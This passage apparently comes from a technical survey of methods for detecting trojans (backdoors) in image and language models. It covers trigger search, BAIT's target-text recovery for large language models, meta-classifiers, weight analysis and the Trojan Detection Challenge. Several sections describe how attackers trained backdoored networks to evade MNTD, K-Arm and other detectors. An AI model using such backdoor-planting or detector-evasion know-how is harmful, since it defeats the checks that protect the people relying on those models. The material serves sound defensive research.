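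K-Arm was the most accurate in rounds 0, 1 and 3. Its figures for rounds 2 to 4 are close to those that Shen and colleagues published for K-Arm without pre-screening or the symmetry test. Their accuracies with both features would beat DISTIL and TRODO in all three rounds, though their tests left out filter trojans. DISTIL's clearest advantage is in round 11, where the networks have up to 130 classes and up to four triggers. *DISTIL* (2025) calls these figures accuracies, but its supplement labels the same numbers AUROCs, so comparisons with other published scores need care.

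Much of DISTIL's accuracy comes from the diffusion model. When Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues optimised pixels directly instead, accuracy fell by about 9 points in round 0 and 24 in round 4. DISTIL also identified the correct target label for about 72% of the trojaned traffic-sign networks, compared with about 42% for Neural Cleanse.

On one graphics card, a full scan averaged half an hour per network in round 2, about two hours in round 4 and 14.4 hours in round 11. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one least similar to it according to the network. This version took 12 minutes in round 11 and was 2 to 6 points less accurate across the rounds.

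DISTIL can also scan object-detection networks, which locate objects in a scene. Its accuracy on TrojAI's object-detection networks was 63.7%, compared with 46% to 51% for the three original scanners. The Purdue group's ODSCAN, built for this task, reached an AUROC of 95.1% in the same round of the competition.

### From pixels to words

A program can brighten a pixel very slightly and calculate the effect on the logits, but it cannot change a word by a small amount. A language network receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Gradients show how to improve these numbers, but the improved numbers hardly ever match the embedding of a real token. Trying every possible trigger is not feasible either. BERT, a widely used language network, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows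 about 28 trillion three-token triggers.

PICCOLO, the Purdue group's scanner for text classifiers, makes the search continuous again by mixing words. It inserts an unknown word into sample sentences and gives every word i in the vocabulary a probability p_i of being that word. The embedding of the unknown word is the weighted average

e = p_1 · E_1 + p_2 · E_2 + … + p_n · E_n

where E_i is the embedding of word i. Suppose that a vocabulary has three words whose embeddings are the single numbers 1, 4 and 9. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the average is 6.9. No word has this embedding, but the program can now shift probability gradually towards whichever words best change the classifier's answer.

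The most probable words often don't form the exact trigger, so they may not change many answers by themselves. PICCOLO therefore also checks whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to any of these words. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of about 90% on 3,839 networks, about half of them trojaned. PICCOLO took first place in rounds 6 and 7 of TrojAI.

A related method, DBS, forces the mixture to settle on real tokens. It gives each token an adjustable score z_i and computes the probabilities with a temperature T:

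p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_n/T))

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 raises the first token's probability to 0.98. A search that begins at a low temperature easily gets stuck on a wrong token, so DBS starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it.

The next table gives AUROCs in TrojAI's language rounds for the three teams whose trigger-inversion results Reese and colleagues list.

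| Round | Task | Purdue | Indiana University | SRI International |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Positive or negative review | 94% | 95% | – |
| April 2021 | Positive or negative review | 94% | 79% | – |
| May 2021 | Finding names in a text | 92% | 83% | – |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 92% | 84% | – |
| January 2022 | Several tasks | 92% | 75% | 85% |
| April 2024 | Free text from a large language model | 100% | – | 100% |

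Natural features cause problems in text too, since adding "terrible" makes even a trojan-free model classify many reviews as negative. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes words that already point strongly to the target answer. It then ranks the remaining tokens one by one and builds longer triggers from them, without using mixtures. An exclusion rule that is too strict can remove the attacker's words, but recovering only part of a trigger may still be enough to detect the trojan.

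Longer triggers remain difficult to recover. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tests trigger recovery on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 language models used as classifiers, with either the single token "mb" or the phrase "Tell me seriously" as the trigger. The paper's own token-by-token search did best by far. Several older methods found "mb" in some networks but not in others, and did much worse on the phrase. On the larger Qwen3 model, one of them scored 10 out of 10 for the single token but 5 and 8 out of 30 for the phrase. PICCOLO could not be tested on the single token because "mb" is not in its vocabulary.

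A trigger can also be split between a picture and a question about it, so that neither half works alone. SRI's TIJO searches for both halves together. It looks for the visual half in the features extracted from the picture, because the extraction step is separate from the rest of the network. On a public set of such trojans, TIJO raised AUROC from 60% to 92%.

### When the output is free text

All these text searches depend on knowing which outputs the attacker might want. A review classifier has two labels, so a scanner can try each in turn. A large language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 10^45 different outputs of just ten tokens, too many for a scanner to search for a trigger for each one.

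BAIT, also from the Purdue group, looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A model that learns to produce the target text after a trigger also learns that each token of the text follows the previous ones. If the defender supplies the first token, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger.

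BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuations. If a starting token leads to nearly the same continuation with high probability after every prompt, BAIT reports a trojan. This takes tens of thousands of starts instead of 10^45 searches. The Purdue group proved that the probability stays high at each step under certain assumptions about the training. Because a small set of prompts gives only rough averages, BAIT follows several candidate tokens at each step and drops the unpromising ones.

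The group tested BAIT on 125 models:

- 12 came from TrojAI.
- The group fine-tuned another 110 itself, from open models such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma.
- The last three were closed OpenAI models, which the group trojaned through the company's fine-tuning service.

Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 98%, compared with 61% for five older search methods, including DBS. The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage because they had to find a trigger and a target text at the same time.

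SRI's entry in the same TrojAI round looked instead for text whose beginning makes its ending far more likely than that ending ordinarily is, a sign that the model has memorised a rare sequence. It also had a perfect AUROC.

Despite these results, the same report concludes that large language models are an unsolved security problem and that new attacks make traditional detection infeasible. The results and the conclusion concern different kinds of trojan. The targets in BAIT's tests were fixed texts, mostly of five to 20 words, and both methods look for a fixed sequence. Reese and colleagues are concerned about triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. A trojan's response can also vary. If a trojan made a model write code with a different security flaw each time, BAIT would have no single target text to recover.

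## Detectors trained on example models and detectors that measure trigger specificity

Detectors trained on example models and detectors that measure trigger specificity both test a network for trojans without searching for a trigger. The first kind can run the network on a few fixed inputs, chosen with the help of the example models, and classify the outputs. The second kind stamps random patterns on ordinary pictures and checks whether they push the network towards one class.

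### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a training-based detector called Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). They designed it for a defender who can only submit inputs to the suspect network and read the class probabilities, as on a commercial platform. The defender also needs a small set of clean data for the same task.

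The defender first trains thousands of small example networks, called shadow networks, on her own data. In the main tests there were 2,048 clean ones, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 trojaned ones. For each trojaned network, the program draws a random trigger, target label and share of training data to poison. It stamps the trigger on a picture x with

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

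Here m is a mask of 0s and 1s, t is the trigger's pattern and α is its transparency. If α is 0.8, a trigger pixel of brightness 200 on a picture pixel of brightness 40 gives 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 40 = 72. The program can vary m and α to produce both small solid patches and faint patterns blended into the whole picture. Xu and colleagues call this sampling "jumbo learning".

The shadow networks are much worse at their task than the networks under test, because the defender has only 2% as much data as the full training set. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow networks were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean networks under test. The method therefore relies on trojans affecting weak and strong networks in similar ways.

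Next, the program learns which inputs to use and how to interpret the outputs. It runs every shadow network on ten artificial inputs, or queries. With ten classes, this produces 100 probabilities per network. A small two-layer network, the meta-classifier, converts these into a score for how likely the network is to be trojaned.

Random queries would reveal little, since a trojaned network behaves like a clean one on most inputs. The program starts with random noise and uses the shadow networks' weights to calculate how a slight change in each query would affect the meta-classifier's errors across all those networks. It then adjusts the queries and the meta-classifier together to reduce the errors. The defender has the weights because she trained the shadow networks. To scan a suspect network, she only needs to run it on the ten finished queries and pass the outputs to the meta-classifier.

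The next table gives AUROCs from the original tests, most of which used 256 trojaned and 256 clean networks. The middle column shows results for a version of MNTD trained only on clean shadow networks.

| Task | Trigger | Neural Cleanse | MNTD, clean examples only | MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Patch | 92.4% | 61.6% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Blended | 89.9% | 50% or less | 100.0% |
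| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 53.7% | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 57.2% | 73.8% | 95.5% |
| Spoken commands | Short sound | 91.2% | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 96.7% | 85.9% | 99.8% |
| Electricity use | A few hours altered | – | 94.4% | 98.1% |
| Electricity use | Blended | – | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Film reviews | One or two words | – | 50% or less | 89.2% |

The trojaned examples clearly matter, since the version without them did no better than guessing on two of the nine tests.

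MNTD also detected kinds of trojans it had not been trained on. Its shadow networks' patches were at most 5 × 5 pixels, but its AUROC was between 89% and 99.9% for larger shapes such as a heart or a watermark. On all-to-all trojans, its AUROC was at least 98.6%, compared with about 52% for Neural Cleanse. MNTD did equally well on neuron hijacking, although all its trojaned shadow networks were trained on poisoned data.

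These tests were easy in one respect, because the attacker poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training data. That is often more than a trojan needs, and heavy poisoning may leave traces largely unrelated to the trigger.

### Universal Litmus Patterns

*Universal Litmus Patterns*, by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, uses a very similar procedure. A universal litmus pattern (ULP) is an artificial picture, optimised together with a single-layer classifier that reads the logits the network produces for it. A penalty keeps neighbouring pixels in each pattern similar. Training also randomly switches off some neurons in the example networks so that the patterns depend less on the details of any one network.

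Kolouri and colleagues trained 1,000 to 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, half of them trojaned. Each trojan affected only one victim class. They made 20 small triggers and used ten in the example networks and the other ten in the test networks. The table gives AUROCs for random noise pictures and for litmus patterns.

| Dataset and architecture | Ten noise pictures | One pattern | Five patterns | Ten patterns |
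|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-like | 86% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-like | 59% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 54% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 58% | 55% | 96% | 96% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-like | 54% | 86% | 94% | 92% |

On MNIST, a classifier given only the networks' outputs for noise did fairly well, so the poisoned networks must have differed from clean ones even on meaningless inputs. Kolouri and colleagues used a default poisoning ratio of 50%, which is heavy whether it means half as many poisoned pictures as clean ones or an equal number. When they lowered the ratio to 1%, the score for noise pictures fell to almost 60%, while the score for five litmus patterns stayed above 95%. The litmus patterns therefore detected more than the side effects of heavy poisoning.

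Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many possible triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to react to some part of it. The test triggers were not used to make the patterns, so if this explanation is right, the trojaned networks must have reacted to shapes that only resembled their own triggers.

### ULP on the TrojAI networks

Shen and colleagues trained ULP on 500 networks from the first TrojAI round and tested it on the 100 hidden ones. Its AUROC was only 0.59, which with 100 networks is hard to distinguish from guessing. Its cross-entropy loss was 1.18, compared with 0.69 for answering 50% every time, so it was evidently often confident and wrong.

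They offer two possible explanations. One is that the classes differ between TrojAI networks, whereas each of ULP's original tests used a fixed set. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the fourth logit always stood for "cat", so the classifier could learn what an unusual value there meant. In TrojAI, the fourth logit stands for different traffic signs in different networks.

The other explanation is that the classifier overfit, learning peculiarities of its 500 examples that did not recur in the test networks. Shen and colleagues think this happens easily because the TrojAI triggers have few features in common. In the original tests, by contrast, all the triggers for a dataset were small patches of the same size. Shen and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately, but one could by training ULP on TrojAI-style networks with a fixed set of classes and equally varied triggers.

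ULP was not run on later rounds because it could not handle the variation in network structure. One obstacle is that its classifier takes a fixed number of logits, while ten patterns produce 50 logits in a network with five classes and 230 in a network with 23. MNTD's meta-classifier has the same limitation.

### Learning from the weights

A training-based detector can also examine the weights without running the network. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) does this with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the weights by a coefficient and adds up the results.

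*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* found that sorting the weights first was important for networks trained from random starting weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the hundredth weight in one network has no particular connection to the hundredth in another. After sorting, the detector compares weights of the same rank, such as the largest in each network.

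Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks for which the defender has a reference set. In large, complex networks, a trojan changes the weights too little to stand out statistically.

### Measuring specificity

A specificity-based detector needs no example networks to compute its score. Mazeika and colleagues included one among the detectors that entrants in their contest had to evade. It works in four steps:

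1. Stamp random triggers on ordinary pictures from the network's task.
2. Run the network on the stamped pictures and record the class probabilities.
3. Average the probabilities for each class over all the pictures.
4. Compute the negative entropy of this average. A higher score is more suspicious.

If p_i is the average probability of class i, the score is

p_1 · log p_1 + p_2 · log p_2 + … + p_n · log p_n

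The score is lowest when the average is spread evenly over the classes and rises to zero when one class receives all the probability.

Suppose a network has four classes, and the defender uses equally many pictures of each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the network is always fully confident and is right unless a stamped pattern changes its answer to class 3. The table uses natural logarithms.

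| Network | Stamped pictures sent to class 3 by the pattern | Average probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.386 |
| Trojaned, low specificity | 50% | 0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.125 | −1.074 |
| Trojaned, high specificity | 2% | 0.245, 0.245, 0.265, 0.245 | −1.386 |
| Clean, but easily confused | 20% | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | −1.332 |

A threshold of −1.2 would flag only the second network. The trojan in the third responds so rarely to random patterns that its score matches the clean network's to three decimal places. The fourth network has no trojan but tends to output "class 3" when a patch hides part of the picture. A trojan that responded to 20% of random patterns would have the same score as this fourth network, so the defender needs clean networks for comparison.

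The predictions have to be averaged before the entropy is computed. Each prediction in this example is fully confident and has an entropy of zero, so averaging the individual entropies would give zero for all four networks.

This order can also hide the effect of an all-to-all trojan. If a random pattern sets one off, the network labels pictures of class 1 as class 2, pictures of class 2 as class 3, and so on. With equally many pictures of each class, the average stays even and the score does not change, although every prediction is wrong.

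### Why unintended triggers help the defender

Ordinary poisoning does little to make a network respond only to the attacker's exact trigger. The training data contain many pictures with the attacker's yellow square and the false label, but usually none with a blue square and the correct label. A network that treats any odd square as the trigger therefore makes no more errors on these data than one that responds only to the yellow square. Mazeika and colleagues trained the trojans in their contest to respond only to the intended pattern, because this makes them harder to detect.

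Neural Cleanse also benefits from low trigger specificity. If the hijacked face-recognition networks had responded only to the complete planted triggers, its search could not have found much smaller substitutes, and the target labels would have stood out less.

The two methods can still disagree. Suppose a trojan responds whenever six particular pixels in a black-and-white patch are white. A random patch in the right place has a 1 in 64 chance of setting it off. If the trojan requires 20 white pixels, the chance is about one in a million, so random patterns will almost never reveal it. Neural Cleanse might find either trigger, because it uses the network's gradients to improve a pattern step by step. A trojan that responds to many kinds of faint noise over the whole picture may have no small trigger for Neural Cleanse to find, but random noise could often set it off.

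### The accuracy-based detector

Mazeika and colleagues' accuracy-based detector is simpler still. It uses only the network's accuracy on clean pictures, which planting a trojan can slightly reduce.

The difference in accuracy between clean and trojaned networks can be small. In the MNTD tests, average accuracy on digits was 98.47% for clean networks, 98.35% for those with patch trojans and 98.24% for those with blended trojans. On spoken commands, the networks with blended trojans were slightly more accurate than the clean ones, at 83.56% against 83.43%.

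A defender can use differences in accuracy to detect trojans only if she knows how much accuracy varies among clean networks with the same architecture and training. Shorter training can also make a network less accurate. Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a trojan, and normal accuracy is no evidence that a network is clean.

### What each detector needs

The table compares what the detectors require and what they report. The times for MNTD and ULP exclude preparation.

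| Detector | Example networks | Clean data | Access to the suspect | Time per scan | Target label or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, ABS, K-Arm | None for the search; ABS and K-Arm need some to set a threshold | At least one picture per class for ABS, more for the others | Weights | Minutes to days | Both |
| MNTD | Hundreds to thousands | A small set to train the examples | Class probabilities | About 3 milliseconds | Neither |
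| ULP | About 1,000 | Enough to train the examples | Logits | 10 to 20 milliseconds | Neither |
| Specificity-based | Some to set a threshold | Pictures to stamp | Class probabilities | One run per stamped picture | May suggest the target label |
| Accuracy-based | Clean ones for comparison | Labelled pictures | Predicted labels | One run per picture | Neither |

MNTD and ULP give a defender a score, but no trigger pattern to test on other pictures or use for a repair. Mazeika and colleagues had to change MNTD's output layer before it could predict target labels and trigger locations, whereas Neural Cleanse and ABS produce both as part of their search. The specificity-based detector falls between these two groups, because the class with the highest average probability is a natural candidate for the target label.

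A scanner can usually run on a new architecture without retraining, though its settings and threshold may need adjusting. A training-based detector has to generalize from the networks it was trained on to new ones. Xu and colleagues tested this on dog-versus-cat classifiers with six architectures. In each run, they trained MNTD on five architectures and tested it on the sixth. The AUROCs ranged from 81% to 90%. With only 32 test networks per architecture, each figure has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the differences between architectures may be due to chance.

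Kolouri and colleagues found that litmus patterns made for one type of architecture also worked on another, but less well. Trigger size also mattered. Patterns trained on 7 × 7 triggers had an AUROC of 83% on 5 × 5 triggers, and the reverse gave 80%.

An attacker who has the finished queries and classifier can train a trojaned network to pass the test, and this attack defeated both MNTD and ULP. To counter it, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier secret random weights and tune only the queries, which kept the average AUROC at about 89% under such an attack. The defender can change the secret weights with little computation because she can reuse the shadow networks.

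### When the preparation pays off

Preparing MNTD for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card, nearly all of it spent training 4,096 shadow networks at 12 seconds each. A scan then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At these speeds, MNTD saves time only if the defender scans more than about 860 networks for the same task. Xu and colleagues also got good results with 256 shadow networks, which would lower the threshold to about 55 scans.

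The preparation takes much longer for larger networks. If each shadow network took an hour to train, training 4,096 of them would take 171 days on one GPU, and training 256 would take almost 11 days. A platform that receives many networks for one fixed task could spread this time over all its scans. Someone who has downloaded a single network would usually do better to search it for a trigger.

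## How the detectors score on trojans trained to be hard to detect

Most of the tests described so far used trojans whose makers did nothing to hide them from detectors. An attacker who controls the training can also train a trojaned network to resemble clean ones, which makes the trojan harder to detect. The ABS, K-Arm and MNTD papers each report tests of their own detector on such networks. In 2022 a public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, compared detectors on thousands of these networks.

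### The designers' own tests

Liu and colleagues tested ABS against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to keep any single neuron from revealing the trojan. They tried three versions of this attack on CIFAR-10 networks with NiN, VGG and ResNet110 architectures. The trigger worked on every test picture, and they allowed the networks to lose about three percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. ABS still found all the trojans, but it had to check 40 candidate neurons instead of the usual ten.

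If search time grows in proportion to the number of neurons searched, the wider search would lengthen a scan of a NiN network from about two minutes to six, and of a ResNet110 from about 21 minutes to 71. False alarms probably also become more common, because each extra neuron is another chance to find a natural feature that works like a trigger. Liu and colleagues give no scores for clean networks with 40 candidates, so a defender who uses this setting needs to recalibrate the threshold.

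K-Arm's designers attacked its pre-screening step. Their strongest working attack cut the detection rate from 100% to 40%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 80.0% to 65.5%. The 40% comes from only ten networks, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 12% to 74%.

Pre-screening caused five of the six misses in the ten networks, because it had already dropped the true target. A network with ten classes has only 100 arms, so a defender who suspects this kind of attack could feasibly scan them all. K-Arm's designers did not test whether scanning every arm would restore the detection rate.

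Xu and colleagues gave MNTD's meta-classifier secret random weights because an attacker who knew the plain version could always evade it with a negligible loss of accuracy. To attack this robust version, they built a second copy with different random weights and trained trojaned networks to evade that copy. The table gives the robust version's AUROC on ordinary trojans and on those trained to evade the copy.

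| Task | Trigger | Ordinary trojans | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Patch | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| Handwritten digits | Blended | 99.5% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Spoken commands | Short sound | 96.6% | 88.9% |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 91.9% | 90.5% |
| Electricity use | A few hours altered | 99.9% | 97.3% |
| Electricity use | Blended | 100.0% | 88.8% |
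| Film reviews | One or two words | 96.8% | 94.8% |
| Average | | 96.2% | 89.0% |

The secret weights lower detection scores only slightly on ordinary trojans, for which the plain version averages 97.1%. The exception is blended triggers on CIFAR-10, where the AUROC drops from 95.5% to 84.4% even without an attack.

The attack lowers every score in the table, although Xu and colleagues remark that it sometimes makes trojans easier to detect. Their remark holds only if the scores under attack are compared with the plain version's scores on ordinary trojans, which were lower for CIFAR-10 patches (92.0%) and film reviews (89.2%).

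The detectors cannot be ranked from these three tests, because each attack targets a different weakness and the attackers accepted very different losses of accuracy. Each detector's own designers also decided how hard to attack it.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika and colleagues ran the challenge at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave all participants the same networks. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions.

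For the detection track, the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, and divided them evenly among four image datasets. The MNIST networks were small, with five layers. The networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, were Wide ResNets, and the networks for the GTSRB traffic signs were vision transformers. Half of the trojans used a patch as the trigger, each with a random black-and-white pattern and its own size and position. The other half used random noise blended into the whole picture. All the trojans were universal, with a random target label.

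Participants received a third of the networks with the answers and could train their detectors on them. Another third served for validation and the last third for the final test. Participants could also use the original image datasets, but they were not allowed to train their own trojaned networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power.

Two more tracks tested how much a detector can find out about a trojan. Each had 2,000 networks, all trojaned. Participants had to name the target label in one track and mark the trigger's position and shape in the other. The organisers scored the marked triggers by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the predicted and true triggers share, divided by the total area they cover. Two equal squares that share half their area have an IoU of one third.

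The organisers ran Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS for comparison. The last column of the table covers a final round with 1,000 new MNIST networks.

| Detector | Detection, AUROC | Target label, accuracy | Trigger shape, IoU | Final round, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 55.7% | 6.6% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 41.6% | – | 49.0% |
| Third-best entry | 99.5% | 95.5% | 11.1% | 99.7% |
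| Best entry | 99.98% | 98.6% | 28.4% | 100% |

The test set in the detection track has 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The best entry ranked about 50 of these pairs in the wrong order, and Neural Cleanse about 66,000.

Neural Cleanse was better at naming the target label than its detection score would suggest. Averaged over the four datasets, it was right for 55.7% of the networks, while random guessing would be right for about 6%. Every network in this track had a trojan, so Neural Cleanse only had to pick the most suspicious class. Its search evidently found an unusually small trigger for the true target in many networks, but the difference in size was often too slight to tell a trojaned network from a clean one.

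K-Arm has no detection score because it was not among the organisers' baselines. According to the Chinese-language reading notes *论文阅读笔记*, the organisers' accompanying study also left it out and tested six other detectors: Neural Cleanse, ABS, MNTD, the accuracy-based and specificity-based detectors, and a logistic regression on statistics of the weights.

However, there is some indirect evidence about K-Arm. The PurdueRutgers team combined methods from K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, another trigger search, and came second in both tracks for analysing networks known to contain trojans. It identified the target label for 96.2% of the networks and reached an IoU of 28.1%. A well-tuned trigger search can therefore still locate these trojans. Those tracks contained no clean networks, so the result does not show how many false alarms the search would raise.

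### What the winning detectors used

Two of the most successful detectors analyze the weights directly. The Exness team, which won the detection track, computed simple statistics for each layer's weights and trained simple regression models on those statistics, which worked well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. The IUB team, which shared first place in the final round, fed the network's weights as a sequence to a deep time-series classifier, a program that normally looks for patterns in a sequence of measurements, such as a heart recording.

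Reese and colleagues describe similar work by the Indiana University Bloomington group in TrojAI. The group's features include the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights, and histograms of those weights. One of its time-series classifiers, InceptionTime, detects patterns at several scales at once. Another, ROCKET, applies many random filters to the data and trains only a linear classifier on the results, which makes it very fast.

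The same report gives one reason why a universal trojan can detectably change a network's weights. In most image classifiers, the activations in the last hidden layer cannot be negative. When the trigger is present, the target label must score highest for almost any combination of these activations, whereas an ordinary class must score highest only for its own images. Large positive weights therefore tend to accumulate in the target label's row of the last layer, making the sum of that row unusually large.

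A group at the University of California San Diego uses Dixon's Q-test to look for a row of weights with an unusually large sum. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If five rows have sums of 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 4.1, the gap is 1.7 and the range is 2.1, so Q is 0.81. Q would be much lower if the last row's sum were close to the others. This pattern was found in universal trojans in general, and a network trained to resemble clean ones may not have such a conspicuous row. Still, the challenge results suggest that some trace remained in the weights.

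Most winning teams used different methods for different datasets and architectures, and several also searched for triggers. Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well on all the networks.

The labelled examples gave the winners a large advantage over Neural Cleanse and ABS, which test each network without using any others for comparison. The examples came from the same process as the test networks, so a detector could learn the traces that process leaves. A defender who downloads one network has no such examples from the attacker. But the examples alone do not explain the gap, because MNTD also trained on them and scored only 63.4%. MNTD uses only a network's outputs on a few queries, whereas the winning detectors examined the weights.

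Some of the traces may have had nothing to do with trojans. During the contest, a participant found an accidental difference between the clean and trojaned networks in the validation set. The organisers responded with *Addition to the competition rules*, which banned the use of obvious loopholes, such as a counter in the network's file that records the number of picture batches processed. They also checked the winning teams' code by hand. A less obvious by-product of how they made the trojaned networks could still have helped a detector that reads weights.

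### Entries made to evade detection

In another track, participants made trojans instead of detecting them. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the track's official page, lists a $50,000 reward and a submission period from July to October 2022. Each team submitted 200 trojaned MNIST networks with triggers and target labels that the organisers specified. The trigger had to work on more than 97% of test pictures.

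The organisers' server then ran MNTD, the accuracy-based detector and the specificity-based detector on the submission. The submission's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and a lower score was better for the team.

| Trojaned networks | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |
| Organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans | 73.9% |
| Third-place entry | 54.2% |
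| Second-place entry | 52.6% |
| Winning entry | 49.3% |

With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, an AUROC near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The order of the top three entries may therefore be due to chance, but their lead over the organisers' own trojans is too large for chance to explain.

The scoring rule was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the accuracy-based and specificity-based detectors below an AUROC of 50%. An entry could do this if, for example, its trojaned networks were unusually accurate. But a detector with an AUROC of 20% is still informative, since a defender who reverses its ranking gets 80%. All three detectors scored 49.3% or less on the winning entry, so a defender might have learned something by reversing one of them. Mazeika and colleagues report that, after they accounted for this, the top three entries still beat the organisers'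 own trojans.

The result for MNTD is more informative, because the server trained it on four fifths of each entry's own networks and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until it had tested them all. MNTD still did no better than chance on the winning entries. Mazeika and colleagues believe that nobody had completely fooled it under such conditions before. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the robust version of MNTD averaged 89% even though it had not been trained on the attacker's networks. That average therefore reflects one particular attack and does not guarantee similar performance against others. The challenge did not include the robust version.

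Neural Cleanse and ABS did not take part in this track either. The drop from 94.1% to 49.3% is not comparable with their scores in the detection track, which come from different detectors and mostly from larger networks.

### The final round

For the final round, the organisers made new trojans with a method from the evasion track and asked participants to detect them. Half of the 1,000 MNIST networks had a trojan, again divided between patches and blended noise. MNTD and ABS did no better than guessing, and Neural Cleanse scored 60.3%. Mazeika and colleagues say that all three did significantly worse than on the organisers' own hard-to-detect trojans, but two teams separated the clean and trojaned networks perfectly.

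A network can therefore evade several well-known detectors and still be easy to detect with another. If the attacker may have known which detector the defender would use, a clean result from that detector is weak evidence that the network has no trojan.

The perfect scores were on networks made with the NJUST team's method, which had placed second in the evasion track, although Mazeika and colleagues write that the final round used the winning method. They do not report how the weight-based detectors do on the first-place entry. The networks were also very small, and weight analysis has done best on small networks in TrojAI too.

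### Later tests of weight analysis

In their 2026 report, Reese and colleagues tested a much simpler detector, the logistic regression from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, on the challenge's networks. For each dataset they used the 250 labelled training networks, because labels for the others were not available. They held back a tenth of these networks for testing and averaged the results over several trials. The table gives the AUROC with the weights in their original order and after sorting.

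| Dataset | Architecture | Original order | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Five-layer network | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 44% | 90% |

Even this simple method separates the networks well, so the winners' success did not depend on an elaborate classifier. Because each trial tested only about 25 networks, these figures are less certain than those from the challenge.

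Sorting the weights can make detection worse. Most networks in TrojAI's round 11 started from shared pre-trained weights, so a weight's position carries information that sorting discards. Sorting lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80% for ResNets and from 98% to 81% for vision transformers. But the report also gives 99% for sorted weights over the whole round, so the size of the loss is unclear.

The report compares the linear detector with the best other entry in each of several TrojAI rounds. The trojans in these rounds were not specifically trained to evade detection. On image classifiers in round 11, the linear detector had an AUROC of 99%, against 96% for the best other entry. On networks that locate objects, both scored 96% in round 10, but in round 13 the linear detector scored 52%, little better than guessing, while the best other entry scored 93%. A good result on one set of networks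 is therefore weak evidence that weight analysis will work on another.

In a further test, Reese and colleagues trained 400 networks to recognise pictures of clothing and planted two kinds of trigger, a checkerboard and a watermark. Once the weights were sorted, the linear detector needed only 20 example networks to exceed 95%. It reached up to 99% when the example networks had one trigger and the test networks had the other. This suggests that the detector does not simply learn a particular trigger, but the same researchers made all the networks by similar methods, whereas a real defender does not know the attacker's methods.

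Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can deliberately alter the weights to avoid this kind of analysis, and that it provides no trigger as evidence. They propose checking the weights quickly, then searching for triggers in the suspicious networks. This saves time but misses any trojan that gets past either step. If each step independently caught 90% of trojans, the two together would catch 81%. Where evasion is a serious concern, a defender could instead run both on every network and investigate an alarm from either. Under the same assumption, this would catch 99% but require more computation and produce more false alarms.

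### A theoretical limit

Mazeika and colleagues cite a theoretical result that casts doubt on whether better detectors can always find a trojan. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe, an attacker who controls the training can plant a trojan that no efficient test can find by querying the network. Under the same assumption, even a defender who has all the weights cannot find the trojan in certain simple networks built on random features. The challenge's networks were ordinary image classifiers without this construction, so the perfect scores in the final round do not contradict the proof.
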